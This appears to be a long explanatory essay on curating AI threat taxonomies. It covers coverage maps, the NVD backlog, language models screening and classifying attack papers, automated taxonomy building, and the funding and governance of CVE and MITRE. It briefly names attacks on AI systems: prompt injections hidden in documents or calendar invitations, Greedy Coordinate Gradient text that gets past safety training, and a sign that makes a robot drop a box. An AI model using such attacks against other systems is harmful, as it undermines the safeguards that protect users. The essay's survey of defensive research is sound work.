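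*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by AI models, avoids some of these faults. Liu and colleagues sort 58 attacks and 61 defences by 12 places where an attacker can get in. They list each attack mainly under the first part of the system that the attacker corrupts. If a malicious sign on a wall makes a robot drop a box, the attack belongs under the physical environment, even though the damage occurs in the robot's movements. This rule should help different people classify the same attack the same way. They also date their collection to 15 August 2026 and warn that the number of papers on a topic measures researchers' attention, which may differ from the danger.

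### Mapping 1,000 laws and standards

The largest coverage map for AI comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which scored more than 1,000 laws and standards against its 24 risk subdomains. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplied the documents from its AGORA archive and announced the map in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in April 2026.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents by scoring each one. According to CSET, the team had chosen it in a pilot the year before, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. A document must mention the risk itself to score 2 out of 3, and must include clear measures against it, typically at least a paragraph, to score 3. A law that sets up an oversight board doesn't count towards "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board could fail.

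The test of six documents is small, covering 144 risk scores compared with more than 24,000 in the full map. The MIT AI Risk Initiative spot-checks for mistakes and says a systematic validation study is still under way. It has already found that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document contains general language about governance. Its *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on the high count for governance failure, because the model doesn't interpret that category well enough.

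According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, AI welfare and rights appeared in the fewest documents, followed by multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Security weaknesses in AI systems were among the risks that appeared in the most. The model is known to overstate coverage, so its low counts are probably more reliable than its high ones.

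*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* shows how much a coverage figure depends on what counts as covered. It takes 684 federal documents from the map and separates breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those mentions scored 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
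| AI system security | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 5.6% | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |

Toxic content and environmental harm have the same breadth, but more than eight times as many documents contain detailed measures against toxic content as against environmental harm. Security has a breadth of 48.5 per cent, but only 73 of the 684 documents (10.7 per cent) contain detailed measures for it.

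An empty cell in this map can also mislead, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. In a separate survey, 272 experts gave finance the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the federal documents on any broad area of risk mention finance. Banks already have to follow extensive general rules, some of which may deal with the same risks. The map gives a minor proposal the same weight as a major executive order, and it includes bills that never became law. It measures what officials have written about AI, which is a reasonable place to start looking for gaps in the law.

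Averages over many risks can be even harder to interpret. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 laws, company policies and other instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 risks, with an average of 0.64. But a law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the rest would average only 0.10 (3 ÷ 29), even if it was meant to address only that risk. The scores for groups of risks are more informative. Anthropic's safety policy gets 2.3 for alignment and control but 0.3 for economic risks, and the EU AI Act gets 1.3 for alignment and control. These scores are one person's judgements, and Anthropic's policy is a voluntary promise while the AI Act is a binding law.

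### Finding gaps or chasing a score

Coverage maps are most useful for showing people what they have left out. A team with 500 detection rules can't remember them all, and an empty column on the map may show that nobody has written a rule for stolen passwords. The team can confirm this in an afternoon. Finding gaps this way doesn't require a coverage percentage, and mistakes in the map do little harm because someone checks each apparent gap before spending money on it.

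Critics object that the coverage percentage becomes a target. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57 per cent of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked, and they found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers read 90 per cent coverage as "90% secure". Once buyers read coverage this way, the easiest way for a vendor to raise its percentage is to write one weak rule for each empty cell or add labels to its existing rules.

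The evidence for this charge is mixed. The commercial products covered only about half of ATT&CK despite the incentive to cover more, and one vendor's marketing staff welcomed the study as a corrective to the emphasis on coverage. So vendors don't seem to have pursued a higher score above all else. The damage is clearer among buyers, who treat the figure as a measure of safety. MITRE advises against this. In its guidelines, it tells users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, and warns that detecting one way of carrying out a technique doesn't mean detecting the others.

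Coverage maps are therefore worth keeping as an internal tool, but a single coverage percentage is a bad basis for buying a product, setting an insurance premium or rewarding a team.

### What to record in each cell

A company that has to show its map to outsiders should state the taxonomy's version, the date of the last check, and the strength of the evidence in each cell, which makes the map much harder to misread. The scale below is one way to show the strength of the evidence, applied to the company with 40 of 84 techniques covered.

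| Level | Evidence | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The company has written down why the attack can't affect its systems | 12 |
| 0 | Nobody has mapped a defence | 32 |
| 1 | Someone has mapped a defence, with no test result | 20 |
| 2 | The defence stopped one variant in a test | 12 |
| 3 | It stopped several variants, including some its developers hadn't seen | 6 |
| 4 | It stopped independent testers or real attackers | 2 |

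The old formula still gives 48 per cent, but the table also shows that the company has evidence of a working defence for only 20 techniques, or 24 per cent. If a vendor wrote a weak rule for every empty cell, those cells would move from level 0 to level 1, and a buyer would see at once that the new rules had not been tested.

The company should also record who or what made each mapping, as SSSOM does for links between taxonomies. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which links known software flaws to ATT&CK, had one set of mappings made by experts and another that software derived by following links through two intermediate catalogues. The study trained its classifier only on the experts' mappings and kept the derived ones apart as a weaker signal. A coverage map can likewise use a different colour for mappings that no person has checked.

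This evidence takes work to collect and goes out of date when the company changes its AI model, because a defence that stopped an attack on the old model may fail on the new one. Few companies could retest 84 techniques after every change, but they could retest the ones that would do them most harm and let the others drop back to level 1 until someone has time. A second person could map 20 of the company's rules, chosen at random, without seeing the first person's answers. If the two disagree on half of them, the company needs clearer mapping instructions before more tests.

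## Whether curators or AI models can keep up with the volume

A second person can check 20 mappings in a morning, but a taxonomy's curators have to deal with every newly published attack, and the number keeps rising. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's database of known software flaws, shows what can happen when curators fall behind. Each flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Other organisations submit the basic records, and NIST's analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products.

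Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

If a database starts the year with B₀ unfinished records, A new ones arrive and the analysts finish S, the backlog at the end of the year is

B₁ = B₀ + A − S

Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs for 2025, so the backlog grew by more than 6,000 in the analysts' most productive year. The article also cites a forecast by Cisco's Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026. The table shows how that many would affect the backlog.

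| Records enriched in 2026 | Growth in the backlog |
|---|---|
| 42,000 (the same as in 2025) | 28,135 |
| 60,900 (another 45 per cent rise) | 9,235 |
| 70,135 | 0 |

Even with another record rise in output, the backlog would grow faster than it did in 2025. A senior leader at the NVD said it had 21 staff, according to The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026). With that many staff, each person would already have had to handle about 2,000 records a year, or eight every working day.

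On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every new record in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it defines as critical. Other new records stay in the database without those details. NIST also set aside the backlog from before March 2026, and it now re-analyses a changed record only if it knows that the change affects the details its analysts added.

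A company that relies on NIST's product lists to find out which flaws affect it could miss a flaw whose record has no list. NIST admits that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE", and invites users to request enrichment by email. Email requests help only people who already suspect that a flaw matters. A serious flaw in a little-known tool for AI agents might get no attention until attackers had used it. The new rule on changed records also creates stale data, because a severity score can stay in place after the description it was based on has changed.

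Curators of threat taxonomies have a great deal to read but few entries to write, and in that one respect their job is easier than the NVD's. The NVD needs a separate record for every flaw, while a thousand papers on prompt injection can share one taxonomy entry.

### How fast the papers arrive

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found that 863 of 932 papers from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database contained attacks that people can carry out against a deployed language model.

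| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | Attacks presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 |
| 2026, first months | 259 | 1,752 | 357 |

The last row probably covers little more than three months, because the paper gives its access date as 10 April 2026. The rate would then be almost 80 papers a month, up from about 30 in late 2025, though part of the increase may come from improvements in how the database collects papers.

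Totals depend on what people count. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a total of more than 400 attack papers for 2023 to 2025, compared with 604 in the table. For AI agents alone, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) selected 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026, about twice the 2025 monthly rate. Counts based on citations undercount recent work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) warns that its figures for recent years are too low because survey authors haven't yet had time to cite the latest papers.

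### Finding and screening papers

Curators have to find a paper, screen it for relevance, extract the attacks it describes, assign each attack to an entry, and decide whether any attack needs a new entry. Language models do some of these jobs much better than others.

AI models are weak at finding papers. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models had limited success at writing search terms and missed many relevant papers.

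*Taxonomy Maintenance in the Wild over Evolving Scholarly Data* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising method. Its system, GIST, represents each category as a box in a mathematical space, with narrower categories inside broader ones. An empty region inside a box suggests a missing subcategory, so GIST turns that region into a search query. These queries improved the taxonomy's match with an expert-written one by 4.33 points per update on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.17 points from searching for the names of existing categories and 1.30 from searching for the overall topic. A team that searches only for its existing entries will probably find mostly variations on attacks it already knows.

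Screening is the step with the most evidence, nearly all of it from medicine. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts from five reviews. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) used 790 records from a heart-disease review, 93 of them relevant. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (Homiar, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a living review of depression treatments. Recall is the share of relevant papers that a model keeps.

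| Model | Recall | Screening work saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% | 65–97% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | 90–100% | 62–97% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% | 76–99% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | about 84% | Fagerberg and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 97% | about 87% | Fagerberg and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 66–86% | Homiar and colleagues |

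The savings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were calculated from their error rates with 100 abstracts per prompt. The setup matters as much as the model. GPT-5 mini kept 88 per cent of the relevant papers when it received 200 abstracts at once, but only 48 per cent with 400. GPT-4o's perfect recall is based on only three studies, the ones reviewers finally included across the two updates, and its prompts took three months to develop. Results for AI security could be worse, because "describes a new attack" is a vaguer criterion than "is a randomised trial of this drug".

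### Why a missed paper is worse than a false alarm

In Fagerberg's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed none of the 93 relevant papers and kept about 35 irrelevant ones. GPT-5 missed about three and kept about 14 irrelevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the better choice for a threat taxonomy, even though it made more mistakes in total. Someone could remove its 21 extra irrelevant papers in about 40 minutes, at two minutes each. But a person checking only the papers the model kept wouldn't see one it had missed, and that paper might be the only description of a new kind of attack.

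Suppose a screener keeps each relevant paper with probability r, and m papers describe the same attack. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of missing the attack altogether is

(1 − r)ᵐ

A model with 95 per cent recall would miss 5 per cent of attacks described in one paper, 0.25 per cent of those described in two and about 0.01 per cent of those described in three. Nearly all the missed attacks will therefore be described in only one paper, and these are often the newest. The real risk for attacks with several papers is probably higher, since unfamiliar wording that leads a model to reject one paper may also lead it to reject the next.

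A taxonomy can include techniques from papers that its search missed. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against the references in another survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. Their taxonomy already included every technique from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited those 18. Citations can't fill the gap for an attack published last week, because other papers haven't cited it yet.

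Hilkenmeier and colleagues reduce errors by accepting a decision only when three models agree and sending the rest to a person. The models agreed on about four in five abstracts, but in one of the six datasets these agreed decisions missed 15 per cent of the relevant papers, so models can make the same mistakes. The test used only older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A team looking for new attacks could be more cautious and let models reject a paper only when all three agree, with a person reading every paper that at least one model would keep.

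Someone should also read a random sample of the rejected papers. If a sample of 300 contains no relevant papers, the share of relevant papers among all those rejected is probably below 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300, at 95 per cent confidence). Among 5,000 rejected papers, almost 50 could still be relevant.

### Extracting attacks and assigning them to entries

The best evidence on extracting attacks from papers comes from Iyer and colleagues, who used Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert checked 13 of the papers and found that all 76 attacks the model extracted were real, but that it missed nine others. All nine were lesser known, even though some papers described them in as much detail as famous attacks in the same paragraph. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying for a taxonomy that needs to catch new attacks early.

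*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) also found that models omitted or misread information far more often than they invented it. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on medical trials. The models got 82 to 92 per cent of background details right, but only 28 to 81 per cent of results. These models date from 2024, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the accuracy rates.

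The next step is to assign each attack to an entry. Software already does most of this work in OWASP's incident classification and the MIT team's governance map. Iyer's taxonomy has 507 detailed entries, which are also grouped into a table of 24 broad cells. The same test cases can give quite different results when measured against the entries than against the cells.

| Comparison | Same detailed entry | Same broad cell |
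|---|---|---|
| Two human experts, 115 attacks | 70.4% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attacks | 63.0% | 80.5% |

The two models agreed with each other almost as often as the two experts did. The samples differ, so the small gap doesn't show that people are more consistent. The paper reports 92 per cent accuracy for Gemini's assignments, but this figure depends on how strict the judge is. One expert accepted 92 per cent of them and the other only 72 per cent, mostly because the second wanted a more specific entry. Models are therefore good enough to fill in a broad coverage map, but detailed assignments need clear written rules, whether people or models make them.

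### Deciding that an attack needs its own entry

A paper's claim to describe a new attack is a poor guide to whether the taxonomy needs a new entry. Iyer and colleagues identified 2,521 distinct attacks, of which 1,133 still counted as new after checking. Their taxonomy groups them into 401 entries, so most of the new attacks must be variants that can share an entry.

Names cause further confusion. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated way of finding text that gets past a model's safety training, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. The researchers reviewed 76 suspicious claims of novelty by hand and corrected 33. Of those 33, 15 were general labels that the model had mistaken for new attacks, nine were duplicates from the same paper, five were rediscoveries that didn't credit the original, and four were clashes between names.

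The opposite error, filing a new kind of attack under a broad existing entry, is harder to notice. A model that has to choose an existing entry will usually find one that fits loosely. Sixty of the 507 entries had become catch-alls with at least ten techniques each. The largest, for altered images, held 126 attacks, and Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting it into four.

*Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) describes software that avoids forced choices by putting an item in an "unassigned" group if its similarity to every existing category is below a threshold, such as 0.5. A language model then attaches each unassigned item to the closest category, or creates a new category if several items form a coherent group. Curators of a threat taxonomy should make an exception for a single well-documented attack, because waiting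 for similar attacks to form a group could delay its entry by months.

### Taxonomies that models build

Some systems go further and let models create the categories. Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxoAdapt*, start with a short list of categories from a language model and sort a collection of papers into it. The software then looks for two signs that the list needs more detail. If a category without subcategories has too many papers, the software divides it. If many papers in a category fit none of its subcategories, the software adds new ones beside them. The second signal is a simple count:

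u = |P \ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ)|

Here P is the set of papers in the category, and P₁ to Pₖ are the sets in its subcategories. Suppose 100 papers fall under "prompt injection", and 70 of them fit "direct" or "indirect". The other 30 fit neither, so u = 30. With a threshold of 20, the software would look for a new subcategory, perhaps one for injections that stay inactive until triggered.

In tests on computer science papers, TaxoAdapt's sets of subcategories were about 50 per cent more coherent, as scored by GPT-4o, than those of the best competing method. When Kargupta and colleagues ran it on papers from a language-technology conference, it produced 62 categories of research task for 2022 and 99 for 2024. Some of that growth reflects new subjects, but the 2024 collection was also more than three times as large as the 2022 one.

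Ji and colleagues compared GIST with TaxoAdapt on 12 computer science topics, using GPT-5 mini for both. New papers arrived in seven batches. For each batch, the systems either used all the papers again or worked from the new ones. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the final categories matched those in an expert survey.

| System | Method | Score | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
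| TaxoAdapt | Rebuild from all papers | 66.2 | 392 | $11.69 |
| TaxoAdapt | Merge in new papers | 56.7 | 117 | $3.01 |
| GIST | Retrain on all papers | 76.0 | 117 | $2.14 |
| GIST | Update with new papers | 73.5 | 38 | $1.49 |

GIST lost little quality by updating, while TaxoAdapt lost about 14 per cent of its score. None of the topics was a catalogue of attacks. In such a catalogue, GIST may miss a new attack until someone else has written about it, because it learns categories from the sections where authors organise earlier research.

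### A taxonomy nobody can map to

Rebuilding a taxonomy every month is affordable at under $12 a run, but it makes work for everyone who has mapped something to it. Suppose January's run produces "hidden instructions in documents" and "hidden instructions in web pages", and February's produces "instructions that act at once" and "instructions that wait". Both divide indirect prompt injection sensibly, and February's may fit the latest papers better. But each old entry overlaps with both new ones, so someone has to reread every test mapped to the old entries to decide where it now belongs.

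If a share q of mappings survives each rebuild, the share left after k rebuilds is

qᵏ

With q = 0.95, a company that starts with 500 mappings would have 475 correct ones after one rebuild and about 270 after twelve. Monthly rebuilds would therefore break almost half the map in a year, even if each one looked quite stable.

Some of those changes might not reflect new attacks. In *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*, Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026) found that their system's results varied more between runs than those of simpler methods in some settings. Rebuilding a taxonomy from the same papers can therefore produce different categories, and users can't tell whether a category disappeared because the research changed or because the model's output varied. The scores in Ji's comparison don't measure this variation, since two runs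 could match the expert survey equally well with different categories.

Updating in small steps avoids most of the damage. GIST can add a category beside existing ones, divide a category, or group several under a new parent. Only dividing a category requires someone to recheck old mappings. But when GIST adds a category, it doesn't reassign older papers that belong there. The MIT repository seems to have had the same problem with multi-agent risks. GIST also can't remove categories, so mistakes would accumulate.

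### What models should do and what people should decide

The case for giving models most of the work is strong. They can read hundreds of papers a month for a few dollars, and their assignments agree with each other about as well as experts' do. They can also reread old material whenever the categories change. The newest models in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, already have stronger successors, so a team today would probably get lower error rates than those two did.

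The main reason for people to decide a taxonomy's structure is that the papers don't determine a single correct set of categories, and a stronger model wouldn't change that. Liu and colleagues sort attacks on robots by where the attacker gets in, while Iyer and colleagues sort attacks on language models by target and by the defence they get past. Both are reasonable, and the choice depends on who will use the taxonomy. People can also include what researchers have overlooked. Iyer and colleagues added 106 entries for attacks that none of their source papers mentioned, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Splitting an entry also creates work for outsiders, who need someone they can question about the decision.

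The best arrangement is to let models read, extract and assign, and to let people approve changes to the entries. Parts of it already exist. *SCALE* (2026) labels each new category with the update that introduced it and leaves the existing structure alone. *AgenticScholar* (2026) also extends its taxonomy as papers arrive without rebuilding it. The system that Limniatis and colleagues built can change a taxonomy only through a fixed set of operations, and it records the reason for each one. A team could combine these ideas as follows:

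1. The curators freeze every published identifier and definition, so a model can't alter them.
2. Two models from different developers assign each new attack to an entry or to an unassigned list, and quote the passage that supports the choice. A person settles disagreements.
3. A model drafts proposals for new or divided entries. Each draft names the closest existing entries, says whether the new one is equal, broader, narrower or overlapping, and lists the mappings it would affect.
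4. A curator accepts, rewords or rejects the proposal. An accepted entry gets a code that nobody has used before.
5. Once a year, a model rebuilds the whole taxonomy from scratch, for the curators' eyes only. Where several rebuilds divide an entry in the same way, the curators consider a split.

The unassigned list should stay outside the published taxonomy, or it will become an "other" entry whose meaning changes with every release. The annual rebuild lets curators review the literature afresh without breaking anyone's mappings.

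The curators could still become the bottleneck, because a backlog of proposals can grow the same way the NVD's did. If models draft 40 proposals a month and the curators can judge 15, the backlog will grow by 300 a year, or the curators will start approving drafts they haven't read properly. They can prevent this by raising the number of papers that a routine proposal needs. Proposals for attacks that resemble no existing entry should be exempt, because this rule would delay them longest.

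## Who decides what changes, and who pays

Hiring more curators would shorten a backlog of proposals, but their salaries would depend on a funder who could withdraw. The best-documented example of this risk is CVE, the public list that gives each known software flaw a number. MITRE runs it under a contract with the US government. Security tools around the world depend on CVE numbers much as test suites depend on ATLAS or OWASP codes, so CVE's funding crisis suggests what could happen to a threat taxonomy.

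### The CVE crisis of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but list no new flaws. At the 2025 rate, each month of a stoppage would have left about 4,000 flaws without an entry. Mappings to existing numbers would have stayed correct, but people reporting new flaws would have had no common number to cite, so two companies could have described the same flaw without realising it.

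The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for CVE, extended the contract by 11 months that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. Hours before CISA announced this, some CVE board members had said they would set up a separate body, the CVE Foundation, to end the programme's dependence on one government. KrebsOnSecurity found that the foundation's website was less than a day old and contained only a press release, so the foundation could hardly have taken over that week.

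The contract was worth about $40 million, according to public spending records, which is a small sum for a federal government. People close to the programme said its money had arrived at the last minute before. CISA's budgeting for CVE was probably a bigger problem than the cost. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the foundation, says in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) that CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever money CISA had left over.

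Other organisations also prepared. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own system for identifying flaws, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case MITRE stopped issuing them. Neither would fully replace CVE. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the European database is based on CVE numbers, and a reserved block eventually runs out.

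### A secure budget and a secret contract

CISA argued in September 2025 that it should keep control of CVE, warning in a statement that private organisations "face conflicts of interest" and would put shareholders ahead of national security. It was also considering ways to diversify the funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. When the CVE Board discussed CISA's plans that month, one member objected to a passage describing the board as advisory, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). CISA's representative repeated its promise to fund the programme.

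The 11-month extension was due to end in March 2026. On 21 January, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning went well beyond that date. At the same meeting, a member asked again to see the contract between MITRE and CISA, and the secretariat again said it couldn't provide it. According to CSO Online, MITRE cited legal protections. One of the publication's sources called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number", and its sources said that CVE seemed to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget.

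The assurance has held so far, but board members can't check how long the money will last, what CISA expects in return or how either side could end the agreement. MITRE could withhold commercially sensitive details and still publish the end date and notice period, which users need to plan.

In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). The table follows an analysis that Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, wrote for the security company runZero (2026).

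| | In mid-2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | MITRE operates CVE and CISA sponsors it | CISA has legal authority over CVE |
| Board | 24 seats, including three liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Appointments | CISA has three seats but appoints nobody else | CISA's director appoints all rotating members |
| Money | CISA pays year by year | Money that Congress approves stays available until spent |

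The amendment in the last row would keep unspent money from expiring, but Congress would still have to approve the funding. It would also let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad. To protect the board's independence, it would let the director remove members only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty, and would require the director to choose at least five of the first rotating members from the existing board.

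Beardsley likes much of the proposal but worries that open US control could encourage other countries to set up their own numbering systems. This concern is realistic, since CSO Online reports that Europeans have discussed amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to cite an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Companies that sell in both markets would then need to map one very long list of flaws to another.

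House members voted down the procedural rule for the whole defence bill on 30 June, and the House had still not debated the amendment when Beardsley wrote. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for CVE to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

In a new framework for CVE published on 22 September, CISA suggests measuring how quickly the programme makes decisions and resolves conflicts of interest. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. The workload is also growing faster than expected. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 new CVEs for 2026, over a third more than Gamblin's earlier forecast.

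Money alone doesn't keep a programme stable either. In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's head of vulnerability response, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). She had represented CISA at both of the board's August meetings.

### Who can stop the money

Threat taxonomies have more varied funding than CVE, and each arrangement has its own weak point.

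| Taxonomy or project | Who pays | Who could stop it | What the funder gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One US agency | CISA or Congress | Common numbers for its own alerts, and influence over the programme |
| Secure AI, which adds to ATLAS | Member companies of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense | Several members leaving together | A say in what the project works on |
| OWASP's AI lists | Sponsors, with volunteers giving their time | Sponsors leaving or volunteers losing interest | Publicity and a link with a trusted name |
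| MIT AI Risk Repository | A university research project | Whoever funds the research | Published research that others cite |
| Cisco's framework | Cisco | Cisco | A taxonomy that suits its products |

If the largest funder pays a share w of the budget, the share left after it withdraws is

1 − w

CVE gets its whole budget from one funder (w = 1), so losing that funder would leave nothing. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their part in the Secure AI project. If each paid an equal share, losing one would leave 94 per cent of the budget. The loss would be larger if several companies left for the same reason. Five of the 16 are banks, which might all cut spending in the same financial crisis.

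Shared funding also has a free-rider problem. Anyone can use ATLAS without paying, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Membership therefore has to offer something extra, such as influence over the work. A government can fund a public resource without needing a commercial return, which is the best argument for CISA's model. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that several governments jointly fund a global catalogue of flaws. This would keep the public purpose and prevent any one country from stopping the work, but the governments would have to agree on who makes the decisions.

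OWASP's project depends on volunteers as well as sponsors. In September 2026, OWASP announced four new sponsors, two gold and two silver, and counted more than 30,000 members in its LinkedIn group. Membership in that group is a poor measure of how many people would write or review an entry. The project could miss an edition if a few experienced volunteers left, even if it kept all its sponsors.

The AI Risk Repository's funding is harder to assess. In its account of who runs the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its eight core staff and dozens of students, fellows and other collaborators, but doesn't name a funder. Research grants usually have an end date, and students and fellows usually leave within a few years. If the initiative published how long the project is funded, users could better decide how much to rely on it.

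A company that publishes its own taxonomy can update it faster than any of these groups because it needs no outside agreement. Chang and colleagues promise that Cisco's framework, with its 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, will be "dynamically updated" as threats emerge. But Cisco could end the updates if its strategy changed, and users would have no vote. Cisco's codes are also fragile in the same way as ATT&CK's sub-technique codes, because the first number in a code such as AITech-1.1 identifies the attacker's objective.

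### Who has the last word

MITRE makes the final decisions about ATT&CK. In February 2026 it set up an Advisory Council to advise on strategy, content, quality standards and long-term funding. MITRE calls the council independent but gives it no governing authority, and promises only to consider its recommendations.

Six of the council's 12 members work for companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. Two work for MITRE, two for large users of ATT&CK (JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare), and one for CISA. The twelfth is an emeritus professor. Small companies, which have the least time to repair broken mappings, have no obvious representative. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and HCA Healthcare also belong to the group behind Secure AI, so these four companies can influence both of MITRE's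 registries.

A good reason to keep such a council advisory is that a single team can apply the same definitions throughout, while twelve people with different products and customers could easily negotiate a catalogue full of compromises. The drawback is that nobody outside MITRE can stop a change that causes trouble for users, such as the reuse of TA0005 for "Stealth".

The CVE board has more power than its "advisory" label suggests. In August 2026, it opened one-week votes on two policies, after giving members about three weeks to comment on them, and a two-week vote on new rules for assigning numbers (CVE Board, 2026). But it can't make MITRE carry out technical work. Beardsley writes in his runZero analysis that he is "desperate for some actual board authority" to get the website updated and data standards raised.

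The same August meeting dealt with a problem that taxonomy curators would recognise. Hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE numbers. One had started putting several flaws into a single record because the volume of reports was rising. Security tools are built for one flaw per record, and a company that had fixed one of three bundled flaws would have no separate number for the other two. Board members generally agreed to defend the existing rule, add explanations to the affected records and consult the other authorities. Bundling saved the organisation time but created problems for everyone using the records, which is why users need a voice in such decisions.

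For ATT&CK, a limited power to delay changes would be a reasonable compromise. The council could impose a 60-day delay on any proposal to revoke, narrow or reuse an entry, which would give users time to object to changes that break mappings. MITRE would keep control of the wording and could add new entries at once, so urgent warnings wouldn't be delayed.

### How a proposal becomes an entry

The procedures for outsiders differ in who decides and who gets the credit.

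| | How people contribute | Who decides | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | They send MITRE a description with supporting evidence | MITRE's curators | Contributors, by name on the entry |
| ATLAS | They propose techniques, mitigations or case studies through the website, or join a project such as Secure AI | MITRE's curators | Member companies, in project announcements |
| OWASP's LLM list | They comment on drafts and vote on the risks | Project leaders, using the vote and incident records | Contributors and sponsors |

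Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS's new submission process as easier for contributors, but don't explain how long a review takes or why MITRE might refuse a submission. Neither MITRE nor OWASP publishes a full list of rejected proposals, so anyone who later has the same idea has to start from scratch.

Credit encourages people to propose additions. A company can advertise that it contributed a technique to ATLAS, but it would get much less attention for showing that two existing techniques are duplicates. MITRE and OWASP could correct this with little effort by crediting people who suggest merges, better definitions or withdrawals alongside those who contribute new entries.

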